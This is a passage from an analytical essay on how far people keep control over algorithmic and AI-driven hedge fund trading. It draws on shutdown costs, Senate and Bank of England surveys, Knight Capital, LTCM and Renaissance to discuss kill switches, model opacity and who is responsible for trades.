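The fund in the earlier example has $100 million of capital and $800 million of gross exposure. Suppose its model trades all day without approval, but a committee has a clear right to shut it down. If the committee can meet within an hour and close every position at a cost of 0.25% of gross exposure, leaving the market costs $2 million, or 2% of the fund's capital. People therefore have real control over the fund, even though on most days they choose none of its trades.

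That control can shrink quickly. If many other funds are selling the same shares, the cost of closing the positions could rise to 2% of their value, or $16 million. The committee would keep the same rights, but using them would cost 16% of the fund's capital.

A second fund has the same kind of system and committee but holds $500 million of rarely traded bonds on $100 million of capital. The committee can stop new orders just as fast, but to sell the bonds within a week, the fund would have to accept prices 15% lower and lose $75 million.

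The committee would be just as stuck with the second fund's bonds if its own members had picked them, so the model isn't the cause. LTCM's partners chose their own trades and couldn't get out of them either. Difficulty in cutting positions is therefore not evidence that a model has become independent. The committee's best chance to control the fund came earlier, when it decided how many such bonds the model could buy.

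### What firms report about human control

Majority staff of the US Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2024) asked six hedge fund firms, including Renaissance, Bridgewater and Citadel, how they used AI and machine learning. All six said that people reviewed their systems and trading decisions. None named a specific point at which a person had to intervene, and some largely relied on the systems. The staff found no US regulation on whether or when a person must take part in a trading decision.

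Much of the review happens before a model starts trading. WorldQuant, a quantitative manager, said its portfolio managers review strategies produced with deep learning, which then go through the firm's usual tests and approvals. Renaissance said people monitor its trades and results "around the clock". Neither practice means that a person approves each trade.

The six firms also said they generally did not use machine learning to trade without human involvement. But "involvement" can mean anything from designing a model to approving an order. Numerai, a fund that *Wired* had described as letting an AI system choose all its trades, told the staff it did not use "AI trading". It defined the term as using fully autonomous systems to place trades.

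The fund industry's trade body, MFA, dismissed the staff's report as partisan and unrepresentative. Six firms are a small sample, and one of them traded less than $10 million of its own money. Their answers are still useful as their own descriptions of their controls, though the firms had an interest in sounding careful.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives results for the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own. Of these firms, 80% had deployed agents, 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions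 with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades.

These figures probably understate how much trading happens without approval. A firm may not think of an ordinary optimiser as an AI agent, even though it also acts within fixed rules when it sends out orders every morning. The respondents included banks and insurers, so the results are weak evidence about hedge funds.

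The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also gave a figure of 2% for full autonomy, but as a share of AI uses instead of firms. A firm with 50 uses, one of them fully autonomous, would have a rate of 2% by the earlier measure and count as an autonomous firm by the later one. The two figures therefore don't show that autonomy stayed the same.

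JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Financial Times report. Yet Fortune (2024) reported that Bridgewater had launched a $2 billion fund run largely by machine learning. An article that Bridgewater quotes on its website describes the approach as one in which "humans train the machine that determines the rules".

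Both accounts can be true if people control something other than the rules. When Bridgewater was planning the fund in 2023, The Wealth Advisor reported that people would keep control of risk management and have a manual "kill switch". Under that plan, the machine could select the trades while people decided how much to risk and whether to keep trading. None of these accounts mentions anyone using the switch.

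Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* (October 2026) reports executives' remarks on the limits of AI at a Bloomberg conference in New York. Citadel's interim technology chief said the firm had strict controls to keep AI agents inside their designated environments. A Bridgewater partner said that preventing autonomous agents from creating security or operational risks was an unresolved challenge. Both were discussing where agents may operate, not whether a manager would overrule a model's positions in a falling market.

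Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in 2026 that relying on a "human in the loop" for all the actions of AI agents was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. She also said circuit breakers and kill switches might be needed. If firms rely more on stopping a system than on approving its actions in advance, it matters more whether they can stop it in time.

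### What weakens control

Speed is the most obvious threat to human control, because a firm's right to stop its software does less to limit losses the longer the firm takes to act. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital deployed a faulty algorithm that placed about $7 billion of orders in more than 150 shares in less than an hour, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets*. Knight had every right to stop the algorithm, but it lost $460 million. Spread evenly over an hour, that loss comes to $7.7 million a minute, so a five-minute phone call to agree on a shutdown would have cost about $38 million.

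The Congressional Research Service describes a proposal to require a person's approval once a high-speed system passes a set sum of money. The limit would have to apply to the running total, because a faulty program can send thousands of orders that are each too small to need approval. Someone also has to notice the fault first, and DIGIT reports that only around half of the firms in the 2026 British survey said they monitored their AI systems continuously.

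Speed matters less to a fund that trades once a day, since someone can read the list of orders before the market opens. At LTCM and Renaissance, the people in charge had hours or days to argue about what to do.

When nobody can interpret a model's signals, it is hard to judge whether to override them, even with plenty of time. Suppose a manager learns that a retailer has closed its shops. If the model only compares the share price with last year's profits, its forecast doesn't reflect the closures, and excluding the share makes sense. If the forecast comes from a neural network with hundreds of inputs, including card spending, the closures may already have lowered it, in which case the manager would be counting the same news twice.

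Firms can investigate this with Shapley values, one of the most popular methods in the Bank of England's 2024 survey. These estimate how much each input contributed to a forecast by considering all possible combinations of inputs. For a forecast return of 2%, the method might attribute +3 percentage points to a recent fall in the share price and −1 point to weak card spending. The manager could then see that the model had taken some account of the closures, but not whether a pattern learned in normal times still held.

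In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because outside suppliers had built some of it. In 2026, according to 凤凰网, only 24% said they deeply understood their suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

Some trading firms prefer simpler models for this reason. AI Capital Management, the smallest of the six firms in the Senate inquiry, said it used small models because it wanted to see how they reached their results. Bridgewater has publicly described its learning process as "explicable", though an outsider can't check how well its managers understand it.

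People can halve every position without understanding a model's forecasts. A model's opacity mainly hinders precise overrides, such as excluding one share or reweighting one signal, and leaves people with the bluntest ones. It also leaves them with little basis for intervening except the fund's losses, which are a poor reason to do so.

People can also lose the skill that an override requires. Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned at the New York conference against "cognitive surrender", in which employees depend too heavily on what AI produces. He was talking about investment work in general, but a fund that rarely overrides its model can also lose experience through staff turnover. If it overrides the model once every three years and a fifth of its staff leave each year, only about half of those who handled one override will still be there for the next.

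When bond dealers shut off their pricing algorithms in March 2020, they could go back to trading by phone, presumably because they still employed people who were used to it. A fund with thousands of small positions has no comparable fallback, because its staff could hardly learn to manage them all by hand, although they could rehearse cutting them in an emergency.

Some investors deliberately weaken human control by paying a fund to stick to its model's rules. A manager whose override loses money also disappoints these clients, even if the contract allowed it. The same loss would be easier to defend if the manager had followed the model, because the manager could point to the tests it had passed. Managers may therefore hesitate to override a model when they should.

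People seldom predict better than formulas, so investors may be right to want managers to hesitate before overriding a model. But they don't always reward this hesitation. For example, Renaissance's clients asked for billions back after its poor results in 2020.

### Who makes the decisions

One reading of these cases is that trading models are tools. People choose how much money a model manages, set its risk limits and can switch it off. LTCM's partners used their models as guides in 1998, Simons overrode his model to cut positions in 2007, and Coatue's executives took their quant fund out of the market in 2020.

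But someone who can stop a model may still be unable to choose its positions. Simons could reduce gross exposure, but neither he nor anyone else at Renaissance could have calculated thousands of position weights by hand in an afternoon, so he could only scale the model's chosen positions up or down. Most of the crisis overrides that firms have described follow this pattern, although BlackRock's Rosenberg went further in 2020 by reducing the weight of particular signals. The model is therefore more than a passive instrument, but people still control gross exposure, which largely determines whether the fund survives.

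The opposite reading is based on how rare overrides seem to be. If people follow a model on 99 days out of 100, it arguably determines the fund's trades in practice, even if they keep the right to override it. Renaissance in 2020 fits this reading fairly well, since its letters to investors mentioned no override. August 2007 fits badly because Simons stepped in, and LTCM in 1998 doesn't fit at all because its partners made the trading decisions themselves.

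The rarity of overrides is also a poor measure of who holds power. Two funds might each override their models on 3 of the year's 250 trading days. At the first, the portfolio manager reads the orders every morning and finds no reason to object on the remaining 247 days. At the second, nobody looks at the orders until something goes wrong. Only the first fund has a person who decides to follow the model on the days without an override.

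Bridgewater's choice not to intervene in March 2020 was also such a decision. To tell the two funds apart, an investor would need to know how often people seriously considered an override but declined, and how often they went ahead. Neither the manager surveys nor the Senate inquiry measured that.

Systematic trading may have no single decision-maker. People design the model, choose its data, give it capital and revise it after losses, while its output shapes their view of what is cheap or risky. In 1998, LTCM's partners relied on risk estimates that included correlations they had raised by hand. The quant funds of August 2007 held similar shares partly because their managers had tested ideas on the same historical data. In March 2020, Rosenberg adjusted some signals, and the model turned them into trades.

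Even within one firm, some models contain more human judgment than others. Bridgewater told the Senate staff that it called its older investment systems "expert systems" because they turn a particular person's expertise into an automated model. In its machine-learning fund, the computer derives the rules, so they contain less of any one manager's reasoning. People still decide what the computer learns from and what it should aim for.

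This reading explains where a fund's positions come from better than it explains who is responsible for them. Even when a model has mixed origins, we can often identify who could have changed a particular trade. In August 2007, for example, Simons had the power to change his fund's trades and used it. The SEC held Two Sigma responsible for failing to prevent one researcher's unauthorised changes. If firms could blame every loss on an inseparable mixture of people and software, nobody would have to answer for leaving a model running or switching it off.
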